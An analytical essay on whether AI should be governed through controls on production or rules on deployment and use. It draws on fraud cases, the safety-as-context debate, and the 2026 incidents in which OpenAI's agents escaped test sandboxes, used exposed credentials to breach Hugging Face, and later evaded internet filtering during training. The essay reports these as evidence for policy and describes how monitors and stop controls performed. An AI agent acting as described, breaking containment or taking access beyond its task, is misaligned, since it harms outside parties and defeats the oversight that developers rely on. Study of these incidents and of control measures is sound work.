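# Where to govern general-purpose technologies: controls on production or rules on deployment and use

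## The stages at which a technology can be governed

A general-purpose technology is one with many uses across the economy, most of which its maker cannot foresee. Common examples are printing, electricity, computers and large AI models. To limit the harm from such a technology, a government can restrict who makes it, set conditions on its release, or punish people who misuse it. People in AI policy continue to disagree about which of these to rely on. Some argue that controls on production fail and that law should target use. Others reply that some dangers arise before anyone uses the product.

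The term "general-purpose technology" comes from economics. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) gave such technologies three characteristics: many industries use them as inputs, they have room to keep improving, and their improvement makes research in those industries more productive. Their historical examples were the steam engine and the electric motor, and their modern examples were semiconductors and computers. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) adds the factory system, chemical engineering and the internet.

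The features in that definition, which concerns growth rather than danger, also make the technology hard to regulate. A restriction on making it affects every use, good and bad. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer removing an AI model's knowledge of virology, which might hinder a bioterrorist but might also hinder students and scientists working against disease. Regulating at the point of use avoids that problem, but leaves far more people and firms to supervise. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten American firms building the most advanced systems. Downstream of those firms, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports more than 900,000 models on one hosting site, Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified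 versions of earlier ones.

### Five stages, from inputs to use

A model is the trained program, and a system is the model together with its tools, filters and interface. Rules can apply at five stages between the raw materials and the user.

| Stage | What happens | Who acts | What a rule might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Someone assembles chips, computing power and data | Chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers | An export licence for advanced chips; a duty on cloud companies to check who rents large clusters |
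| Development | A developer trains a model | AI laboratories | Tests for dangerous capabilities; a safety plan for any model above a set amount of training compute |
| Release | The developer lets others have the model, as a download or through an interface it controls | Developers, model-hosting sites | A ban on publishing certain models; gradual release to wider groups |
| Deployment | A company puts the model into a product or service | Software companies, app stores, developers that sell their own chatbots | Identity checks, filters, record-keeping |
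| Use | A person or organisation does something with the product | Businesses, public bodies, consumers, criminals | Fraud law; a licence to use the product in medicine |

A company can act at more than one stage. Williams and colleagues point out that OpenAI both makes models and runs a store for applications based on them. Development also continues after release. Williams and colleagues use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies a model that somebody else made, often by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small dataset). Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training at fairly low cost.

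The word "deployer" can also cause confusion because its meaning varies. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems, and deployers, which it defines as those who use a system under their own authority (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is therefore a deployer in EU law. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) uses "deployer" for the party that runs the model for others and "user" for the party that sends it queries. Ansari's usage is better for comparing the stages because it keeps them separate.

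A production control is a rule on who may make a technology, with what inputs, or under what conditions, and it applies before anyone uses the product. A use rule governs what people do with a technology, whoever made it. Rules on inputs and development are clearly production controls, and fraud law is clearly a use rule, but rules on release and deployment are harder to classify. A ban on publishing a model, for example, binds its maker before anyone uses it, yet leaves the maker free to train it. Advocates of governing use generally include deployment in what they want to govern. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) wants law to act on the applications people deal with directly, as he says it did with browsers and websites, and to leave the underlying protocols alone.

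### Early or late, before or after harm

Where a rule attaches in the chain is often confused with whether it applies before or after somebody gets hurt. Economists call the first kind of timing ex ante and the second ex post. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) class safety standards and fees on hazardous activities as ex ante, because they regulate the activity before an accident, and exposure to lawsuits as ex post.

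Rules on use can apply before harm, as a driving licence does, or after it, as a prosecution for dangerous driving does. A developer's liability for the damage its model causes applies at the production stage, but only after harm. Strictly, it is not a production control, because it does not stop the developer from building the model. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have covered developers both before and after harm. It would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans in advance and let the state's attorney general seek damages if their carelessness led to catastrophe.

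The stage at which a rule applies is a separate question from its timing. Perault observes that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer and has no separate regime for how manufacturers make hammers. This comparison changes both the stage (use instead of manufacture) and the timing (punishment instead of permission). Much of the appeal of governing use comes from the timing, because a rule that applies only after harm requires little of honest people. But a rule on use can also require paperwork in advance. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have made companies write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system with a material effect on a consumer's access to jobs, loans, insurance or schooling. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that, as the bill was worded, a business might have had to write an assessment just to advertise a job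 on social media.

The theory of when to intervene is old and fairly settled. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that determine the choice between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that neither method is necessarily better and that using both generally serves society best, because regulators lack perfect information and the chance of escaping suit or being unable to pay weakens the incentive that liability creates. This theory does not favor governing at any particular stage. Liability gives a large developer some incentive to prevent harm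 because the developer is easy to find and can pay a great deal, but an anonymous fraudster abroad may be impossible to find and unable to pay.

"After harm" also describes when the state acts rather than when the rule has its effect. Bernardi and colleagues note that penalties work mainly by deterring people before any harm occurs. A penalty that deters nobody has mostly failed, even if the courts convict many offenders.

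### One cloned voice, five possible rules

In 2025 fraudsters used AI to imitate an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, which he later recovered. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports this case and a larger one. The chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, ordered transfers worth €95 million after receiving a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the head of its parent company, then a call in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer.

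In the simpler version, a bank customer answers the phone, hears what sounds like someone she trusts, and approves a transfer. The caller needed a story, a voice-cloning model and a recording of the trusted person's voice. Current models can work from a few seconds of speech.

Suppose the government had licensed large purchases of AI chips. It would have caught the companies that train the biggest language models and missed this caller completely. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVoice*, trained a voice-cloning model in under ten days on eight chips, starting from a small existing language model and using only open-source speech data. Across 24 languages it beat two leading commercial systems on average in both likeness and accuracy. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, describe a cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or phone. It has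 about 100 million parameters active at each step and trained on 4.5 trillion positions (units of text and audio). A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per active parameter per position:

6 × 10⁸ × 4.5 × 10¹² = 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

That figure leaves out the separate program that encodes the audio, but the omission hardly matters, because the EU's threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP, some 3,700 times higher. A limit low enough to cover eight chips would require a large share of university laboratories and small firms to get a licence.

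At the development stage, a rule could require developers to build speech models whose output carries a machine-readable mark. If the customer's phone company or bank checked for the mark, the rule would expose calls made with any compliant model. It would not cover older models or those from developers outside the jurisdiction. The rule would burden every speech developer, and it would also put the mark on honest narrators' recordings.

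A release rule might forbid anyone to publish the trained parameters of a voice-cloning model, so that people could use such models only through a company's servers. The company could then keep records and cut off abusers. A few years ago, this would have stopped some callers using cloned voices. Today, anyone can download, run and modify open-weight models such as OmniVoice and ZONOS3-Mini, and a government cannot recall copies already on people's machines. The rule would also hurt legitimate users, since OmniVoice covers more than 600 languages, hundreds of which have little support in commercial products.

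Rules on deployment have a narrower target. In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (2025), Consumer Reports examined six commercial services and found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. It called for a technical check that the speaker has consented. Researchers easily made a clone from publicly available audio with those four services, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). A mandatory consent check would catch fraudsters who sign up for such services but not those who run a downloaded model on their own computers. The burden looks modest, since the check would add a step for people who edit audio or produce narration and require some engineering from the companies that serve them.

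Fraud law covers the caller whatever tool he used, which matters because most fraud has no reported link to AI. PPC Land reported that the FBI's complaint centre attributed $893 million of reported losses in 2025 to schemes referencing AI, about 4% of the total of almost $20.9 billion. Fraud law also places no burden on honest users of voice software, but it is hard to enforce across borders. In the Fideuram case, the suspect lives outside Europe, and the missing money passed through a network of foreign accounts into cryptocurrency.

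The law can also regulate parties that have nothing to do with the model. It could require banks to delay unusual transfers or call the customer back on a known number. Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly and alerted other banks, and authorities in China, Portugal and Italy helped recover about €53 million. Bernardi and colleagues call such measures defence and remedy, and neither depends on how the caller made the voice.

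The later rules clearly work better in this example, but the example favors them because the capability is already cheap and public, and the harm requires a human criminal whom everyone agrees to punish. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the different case of a model that learns during training to deceive its users. Users would have little chance of noticing, so a rule addressed to them would make no sense. In a more ordinary case, *Regulating AI Agents* notes that stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data works more reliably in the model itself than in every product that contains it.

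### How the dispute took shape

The current debate dates from 2023, when a much-cited white paper on frontier AI regulation argued for safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. That October, a US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 with a lower threshold of 10²⁵. California's legislature passed SB 1047 the same year, also with a threshold of 10²⁶, but the governor vetoed it in September. According to Ansari, the EU threshold is now in force, the US order has been revoked, and neither put any obligation on inference, the running of a model after training. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) observes, however, that AI bills almost always distinguish the makers of general-purpose models from the companies that build applications on them.

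There are now four positions in this debate. The strictest form of production control is approval regulation, which requires developers to get permission before proceeding. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that the rules start during training at the latest, because thieves could steal a model from then on. The rules would continue after deployment so that a company could not pass inspection and then strip out the safety training.

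Supporters of governing use include investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that published Perault's essay, and some researchers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) proposes dividing fields of application into high-risk ones, where a human must stay involved, and low-risk ones, which regulators can leave to users, with disclaimers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company, with duties that begin once a developer spends, say, $1 billion a year on AI research.

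Others would combine stages. Williams and colleagues favour rules for the original developers and voluntary guidance for everyone who modifies their models, with binding duties for modifiers only if needed. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add controls on inference.

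## Whether a maker can make a general-purpose tool safe

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that began the current debate, argued for acting before a model's release. It dealt with foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and other people adapt to many tasks. It singled out the most capable of these because they might one day help an amateur make a biological weapon or use deception to evade human control. It left out narrow models, such as one that searches for toxic molecules, on the ground that existing law can deal with people who set out to build something dangerous, whereas the maker of a general-purpose model usually intends no harm.

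Their case rests partly on the difficulty of predicting what a model will be able to do. As developers add compute and data, a model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly, but particular skills have improved abruptly, including modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers disagree about how real these jumps are. No developer can test for every task a model might perform. A model's abilities also grow after release, when customers fine-tune it, connect it to search engines and other tools, or discover that it solves harder problems if they ask it to reason step by step.

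Anderljung and colleagues add that deployed models are hard to keep safe, since users keep finding ways around the refusals trained into them. Models also spread, so a bad decision to release one may be impossible to reverse. Rules for sensitive sectors would miss some of the gravest risks, because a regulator can supervise a hospital or an electricity company but has much less power over a terrorist or a hostile government. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers assess dangerous capabilities before release, let outside experts examine the model, base the terms of release on the results, and continue monitoring afterwards. They discuss licensing as an option but do not settle on it.

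Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. If so, laboratory tests will miss some dangerous abilities, and the unpredictability of models is as much a reason to watch them after release as to test them before. The white paper also concedes that whether a model's action does harm may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development. For example, a company can use a model to write internal announcements, and a propagandist can use the same skill to write disinformation.

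### The argument from context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, took that observation much further. Their argument, which is mainly about deliberate misuse, runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm depends mostly on the context in which someone uses it.
2. The developer and the model usually lack that context, and a person who means harm can withhold it.
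3. A safeguard inside the model therefore has to work from the request alone, and it will block many harmless requests, let many harmful ones through, or both.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to a particular person using public information. But the text of such an email is ordinary. It might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to open a document. Only the document is malicious, and the fraudster doesn't need to show it to the model. To make the model refuse all phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails at all.

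They make a similar argument about disinformation. They cite research that found true but misleading stories to be about 50 times as influential as false ones in making people hesitant about vaccines. A propagandist could ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing himself.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded the Google Brain team, made a similar point in 2024 when he opposed SB 1047, the California bill on large AI models. An electric motor can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law held motor manufacturers liable for harmful uses, they would shut down or make motors too small to be of much use.

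The comparison with motors works well for misuse but poorly for defects. A motor manufacturer cannot stop a customer from building a bomb, but it may well be liable for a motor that catches fire in a properly built blender. A model that deceives a customer who is using it as intended looks more like the motor that catches fire. SB 1047 would in any case have tied damages to a developer's carelessness, rather than making the developer liable for whatever a customer does.

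Some arithmetic helps to show how far the argument from context reaches. Let p be the share of requests of some kind that come from people who mean harm, h the harm that a refusal would prevent in each such case, and b the benefit of answering an honest request. Refusing every request of that kind is worthwhile only if

p × h > (1 − p) × b

When a model lacks the context to tell honest requests from malicious ones, refusing them all makes sense only if the harm prevented outweighs the value lost to honest users. Suppose one request in 1,000 for a business email comes from a fraudster. Refusing is worthwhile only if the harm prevented per fraudulent email is more than 999 times the value of an honest one. That seems unlikely, especially as the fraudster can write the email himself. Now suppose one detailed question in a million about altering viruses comes from someone able and willing to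 start an epidemic. The harm prevented per malicious question must then be more than about a million times the value of answering an honest one, and the harm from an epidemic might well be that large.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this reasoning in a footnote about sexual images made without the subject's consent. A model cannot detect whether the person pictured consented, so a developer who wants to prevent the abuse has to block all intimate images. They think this tradeoff is worthwhile and note that many developers make it.

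They would dispute the value of h for biological weapons. They argue that the information is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them and spreading the result. A developer would have to make a model refuse all bioengineering to be sure that it could not assist with any of this. But certainty is a demanding standard, and a safeguard that makes a weapon slower to build, or that stops only the less skilled, may still justify the burden on honest biologists. How much it prevents depends on what models add to a search engine and a textbook, which is an empirical question that the argument from context cannot settle.

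### Where the maker does have the context

Some outputs are harmful in any context. Narayanan and Kapoor name sexual images of children, and they also treat copyrighted text that a model has memorised as a problem whatever the user does with it. A developer can try to prevent these outputs without knowing anything about the user. The same reasoning applies to sensitive training data, which *Regulating AI Agents* would deal with in the model itself.

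Cullen O'Keefe, one of the lead contributors to the 2023 white paper, replied to the essay within weeks in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He accepts several of the essay's points but rejects the claim in its title. He argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of deployment, so it is unhelpful to rule out either in general. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is not useless. They and O'Keefe differ over where to look first. A legislature could not tell from O'Keefe's position which measures belong where, but the inequality above is one way to start sorting them.

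A more serious problem for the second premise comes from Narayanan and Kapoor themselves. They point out that a company that runs a model on its own servers can look at everything an account has asked, perhaps hundreds of requests, which is far easier than judging each request on its own. Investigators can also work backwards from an attack that has already happened.

A developer can learn much more about a user from several requests than from one. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a fraudster, and fraudsters send a certain type of request twice as often as honest customers do. One such request raises the chance of fraud to about 1 in 500, which is too low to justify refusing it. If each request counts as independent evidence, ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the account is then slightly more likely than not to belong to a fraudster. Real requests from one person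 resemble one another, so each one adds less evidence than this calculation assumes.

Ng's manufacturer sells a motor and doesn't see how it is used afterward. A company that hosts a model is more like one that rents out the motor and watches the customer run it. This weakens the inference from "safety is not a property of the model" to "safety is not the maker's job". The trained parameters may contain too little information to distinguish the marketer from the fraudster, but a company that both made the model and runs the service has a fair amount. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

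Monitoring requires a person or another program to read what honest customers write, and a careful criminal can evade it by spreading his requests over many accounts. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could find no reliable evidence of how well it worked, because developers disclosed so little. Monitoring also doesn't cover open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The argument from context still applies almost fully to these models, since the maker has no account history and cannot cut the user off.

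### How well safeguards hold

A fraudster can get a model to write convincing emails without breaching its safeguards, but must breach them to get answers the model would refuse to give. Evidence on how well safeguards prevent such breaches has improved since 2023. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested separate programs that screen what goes into and comes out of one of Anthropic's models. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 or more hours trying to defeat an early version, and none found a single method that drew detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. A later version, aimed at a narrow class of dangerous requests, blocked little else in testing. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

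The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found ways past the safeguards of every system they tested. But defeating the protections against biological misuse took them about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break still stops most people, but it may not stop a state or anyone who can use a method that an expert has already found. These results also concern models whose developers control access, and, as Williams and colleagues noted, anyone with a downloaded copy of a model can undo its safety training at fairly low cost. The 2023 claim that deployed models are hard to keep safe therefore still holds, although hosted models have become considerably harder to misuse in the areas where developers have tried hardest to prevent it.

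OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, meaning a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. It depends instead on isolating the model and monitoring it. This limitation applies while the model has no customers, so it bears on a different premise in the case for governing use.

### Whether a model can do harm before its release

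The claim that nobody can make a general-purpose tool safe is about what happens once people have the tool. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, added a claim about development in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), his reply to the white paper. He argued that a model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns other numbers, and that it does nothing until someone connects it to a system that can act. Since a model cannot cause harm without being used, he concluded, developing one cannot be harmful, and the law should regulate usage and leave development alone.

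This premise is independent of the argument from context. Someone could accept that developers know little about their customers and still think a laboratory can be dangerous. There was little evidence to test the premise against in 2023, but there was a good deal by the summer of 2026.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks with tools such as a command line. They ran inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no direct connection to the internet. To find out the most they could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse cyberattack tasks and left off the classifiers that block such work in its products.

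According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents began on 8 July to exploit a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages to the sandbox, and through it they reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Between 10 and 13 July they combined login credentials that users had left exposed online with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one process to administrator-level control across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

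A research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI never meant to release that model, and only a few of its staff used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could buy, played a smaller part, running without its usual safeguards. Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI says that its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

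Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. At that point it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about other activity on its own network led its staff to credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

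The July attack happened during evaluation, after the models had had enough training to be worth testing. Smaller incidents happened during training. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to compromise the same package server because OpenAI had accidentally given it a task it could not finish without the internet. On 13 May, another agent in training, which did have internet access, used a stranger's exposed credential to look for a file on Hugging Face. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package server, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the run. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

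Anthropic also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI has disclosed separate cases in which its models exceeded the intended limits of tests run by outside evaluators, including the UK institute.

### The pause of September 2026

After the attack, OpenAI stopped some of its research runs and tightened its isolation, which it says cost a lot and delayed its research. In August it also paused some training for two weeks because of the hacking ability of an upcoming model, Astra. On 20 September an agent got out again, this time during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's account at length.

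The agent had to identify a person who had published a blog post, using clues and an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tested its network access and found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups, which turn web addresses into numerical ones. It used the gap to reach a public chatbot, asked a trial question about the capital of France, received the answer, and sent 18 more questions. Most contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to reach more of the internet. This did little damage in itself, but OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

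OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool-based running of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The scoring in that run already penalised what the agent did, so penalties in training may not be enough to prevent such behaviour.

The two episodes also count against extending the argument from context to agents. A fraudster can keep his malicious attachment away from a model that writes emails, but an agent that breaks into a company has to handle other people's credentials and send commands to their machines. Much of the evidence of wrongdoing is therefore in the agent's own record, which a monitor can read. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through the monitoring system it has since expanded, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and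 more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

A replay is an easy test because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the system. The escape in September was a live test. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and staff halted the run by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI has since built a central control that it says can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

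Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. They also wanted developers and outsiders to test models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and gave a fully automated cyberattack as their example. ExploitGym was roughly this kind of test.

### Whether a test counts as use

Howard can answer that the July attack does not refute his premise. He defines development as training a model, and usage as putting it into use as part of a system. An agent with a command line and internet access is clearly a system. On this reading, OpenAI used its models badly, and the trained parameters did no harm while they were only stored on a disk.

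The reply preserves the premise but somewhat weakens the conclusion. "Regulate usage, not development" suggests that a laboratory can build what it likes and need only comply with the law when it sells something. If testing counts as usage, the law may apply to the laboratory's work months before there is a product, a customer or an application.

The training incidents are harder to fit into Howard's distinction between development and use. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs the model on tasks, scores the results and adjusts the parameters to make high scores more likely. When the tasks call for an agent with tools, the developer has to make the model part of a system to train it. By Howard's own definitions, the agent that used a stranger's credential on 13 May was in development and in use at the same time. The line between the two was fairly clear in 2023, when training consisted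 mainly of predicting the next word in a text, but for today's most capable models, part of the training process also counts as use.

OpenAI distinguishes research, in which it trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes, from internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work, and from external deployment. Under this division, the attack on Hugging Face counts as research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company plans to comply with California's law on frontier models and the EU's AI Act, covers models that it has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Rules triggered by deployment could therefore fail to cover a test that goes wrong before either kind of deployment, depending on how a court or regulator interprets the word.

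Laws that don't mention AI may still apply to how a developer tests its models. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on two such laws, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure of 80 counts the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. The state wants injunctions, repayment of any gains and $2,500 for each violation. No court has ruled on the suit, which OpenAI's spokesman said singles out one company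 for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

The suit is encouraging for people who favour governing use, because it applies existing law to conduct after harm has occurred and doesn't depend on licensing the training of models. OpenAI is also a good candidate for liability by Shavell's tests, because it is rich and easy to find. But linking it to the incident took some luck. Hugging Face could not name the model at first, and the link emerged because OpenAI investigated, recognised the credentials and said so. A less forthcoming developer, or one outside the court's reach, might never have faced a claim. A fine after the event is also little help if agents in a test cause more harm than any company could pay for.

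Supporters of this approach can act earlier without abandoning their principles. Howard himself would require disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks and audits in advance for certain kinds of connection. Similar requirements could cover a test environment with a path to the internet, since they would apply to the connection rather than the model.

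People who favour controls on production can fairly say that the events of summer 2026 disproved the idea that a technology becomes dangerous only once customers have it, but they should be careful about drawing further conclusions. Pre-release testing for dangerous capabilities was the leading proposal of the 2023 white paper, and a test of that kind led to the attack. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards because a test with them fully on would not have measured the models' full ability. A law that required more such tests without addressing containment could lead to more such incidents. A veto over release would not have prevented this one, because the main model involved was never going to be released.

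The evidence better fits a narrower duty to contain and monitor capable models during training and testing, stop a run when containment fails, and tell whoever is affected. Motor factories are a closer precedent for this duty than motors. The law can govern fire and fumes inside a factory without deciding which motors the factory may sell or what customers may build with them. Such a duty is still a production control, because it sets conditions on making the technology. But a developer could comply without predicting what customers will do with the finished model, which Narayanan, Kapoor and Ng say a developer cannot do.

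## Whether controls fail because capabilities spread

A duty to contain models during training binds only the laboratories that a government can reach. Opponents of production controls often raise an objection that would apply even to a well-designed rule: other people will soon be able to do whatever the regulated laboratories can do, and the rule will then stop nobody who means harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue along these lines in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

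1. A trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost.
2. The methods for making capable models are widely known.
3. The cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling.
4. Limits on who may build or hold a model with that ability therefore soon stop working, unless the state watches more and more people.

The premises have good support. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says the parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. He estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many organisations publish their complete code, data and training methods. The third premise needs a closer look, because "soon" in the conclusion depends on how fast the cost falls.

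Capabilities can spread when someone copies a finished model, which is quick but requires a leak, a theft or a decision to publish. They can also spread when someone trains a new model, which takes money and skill but doesn't require permission. Limiting chip sales does little to prevent copying, and guarding the servers that hold a model does not stop a rival with its own chips from training another.

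### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether falling costs defeat a control depends on what the control is for. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two kinds of aim. A frontier target concerns whatever systems are the most advanced at the time, as when a government wants to know how quickly the leading laboratories are progressing. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage, however cheap it later becomes.

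Training the world's most advanced AI model costs more each year, so a government that targets only the frontier has just a few very large projects to watch. A fixed level of capability may cost as much at first, but it then gets cheaper and more people can afford it. Toner argues that preventing terrorists from misusing AI means targeting a fixed level of capability, and that nonproliferation, a policy of limiting how many actors can obtain a capability, is poorly suited to that goal.

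Toner asks the reader to imagine that a nuclear bomb needs less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. At first inspectors can track large shipments and enrichment plants. But ordinary soil contains a tiny amount of uranium, so eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, and their work would become more intrusive and less effective. This has not happened with bombs, but Toner thinks it has with AI, where a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found an even shorter interval, reporting in its collection *Open-weight models* that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of the leading models within a year or less.

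### How fast the cost falls

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and the cost then falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it costs

$100 million ÷ rᵗ

If the cost falls by two-thirds each year, the capability costs about $1.2 million after four years and $0.4 million after five. For the first few years, a government that supervised every training run above $1 million would catch anyone who tried to build it. After that, it would have to lower that threshold, which would mean supervising many ordinary companies and university departments.

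Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies those two rates, and a tenfold rate in between, to the same $100 million.

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After four years | After five years | Time to reach $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million | $1.2 million | $0.4 million | 4.2 years |
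| 10 times | $10 million | $1 million | $10,000 | $1,000 | 2 years |
| 60 times | $1.7 million | $28,000 | $8 | 13 cents | 1.1 years |

A sixtyfold annual fall in price may describe a short period or one kind of task, but it cannot continue for five years, because training a dangerous model would then cost 13 cents. The tenfold row also looks doubtful by the end. The early columns are more useful, and suggest that a government relying on the price of training has between one and four years before a $100 million capability costs $1 million.

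The published rates also cover only compute. Chips are getting cheaper too, so the dollar cost should fall faster than the table shows. But a newcomer also has to pay for data, failed experiments and people who know the improved methods, and those costs may not fall at the same rate.

By the same formula, a rule that makes a capability k times as expensive for outsiders delays them by roughly log k ÷ log r years, where r is the factor by which costs fall each year. Making it ten times as expensive delays them by about two years if costs fall threefold a year, and by less than seven months if costs fall sixtyfold. Legal thresholds set in training compute become less effective over time for the same reason.

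### How far open-weight models lag

Criminals don't have to wait until they can afford to train a model if a richer developer publishes one. It is therefore more urgent to measure how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which run only on their developers' servers.

In the latest figure for hacking ability, reported on 16 October 2026, Epoch AI found that the leading open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the lag across abilities in general at a shorter four months on average since January, slightly more than the roughly three months the group measured in October 2025.

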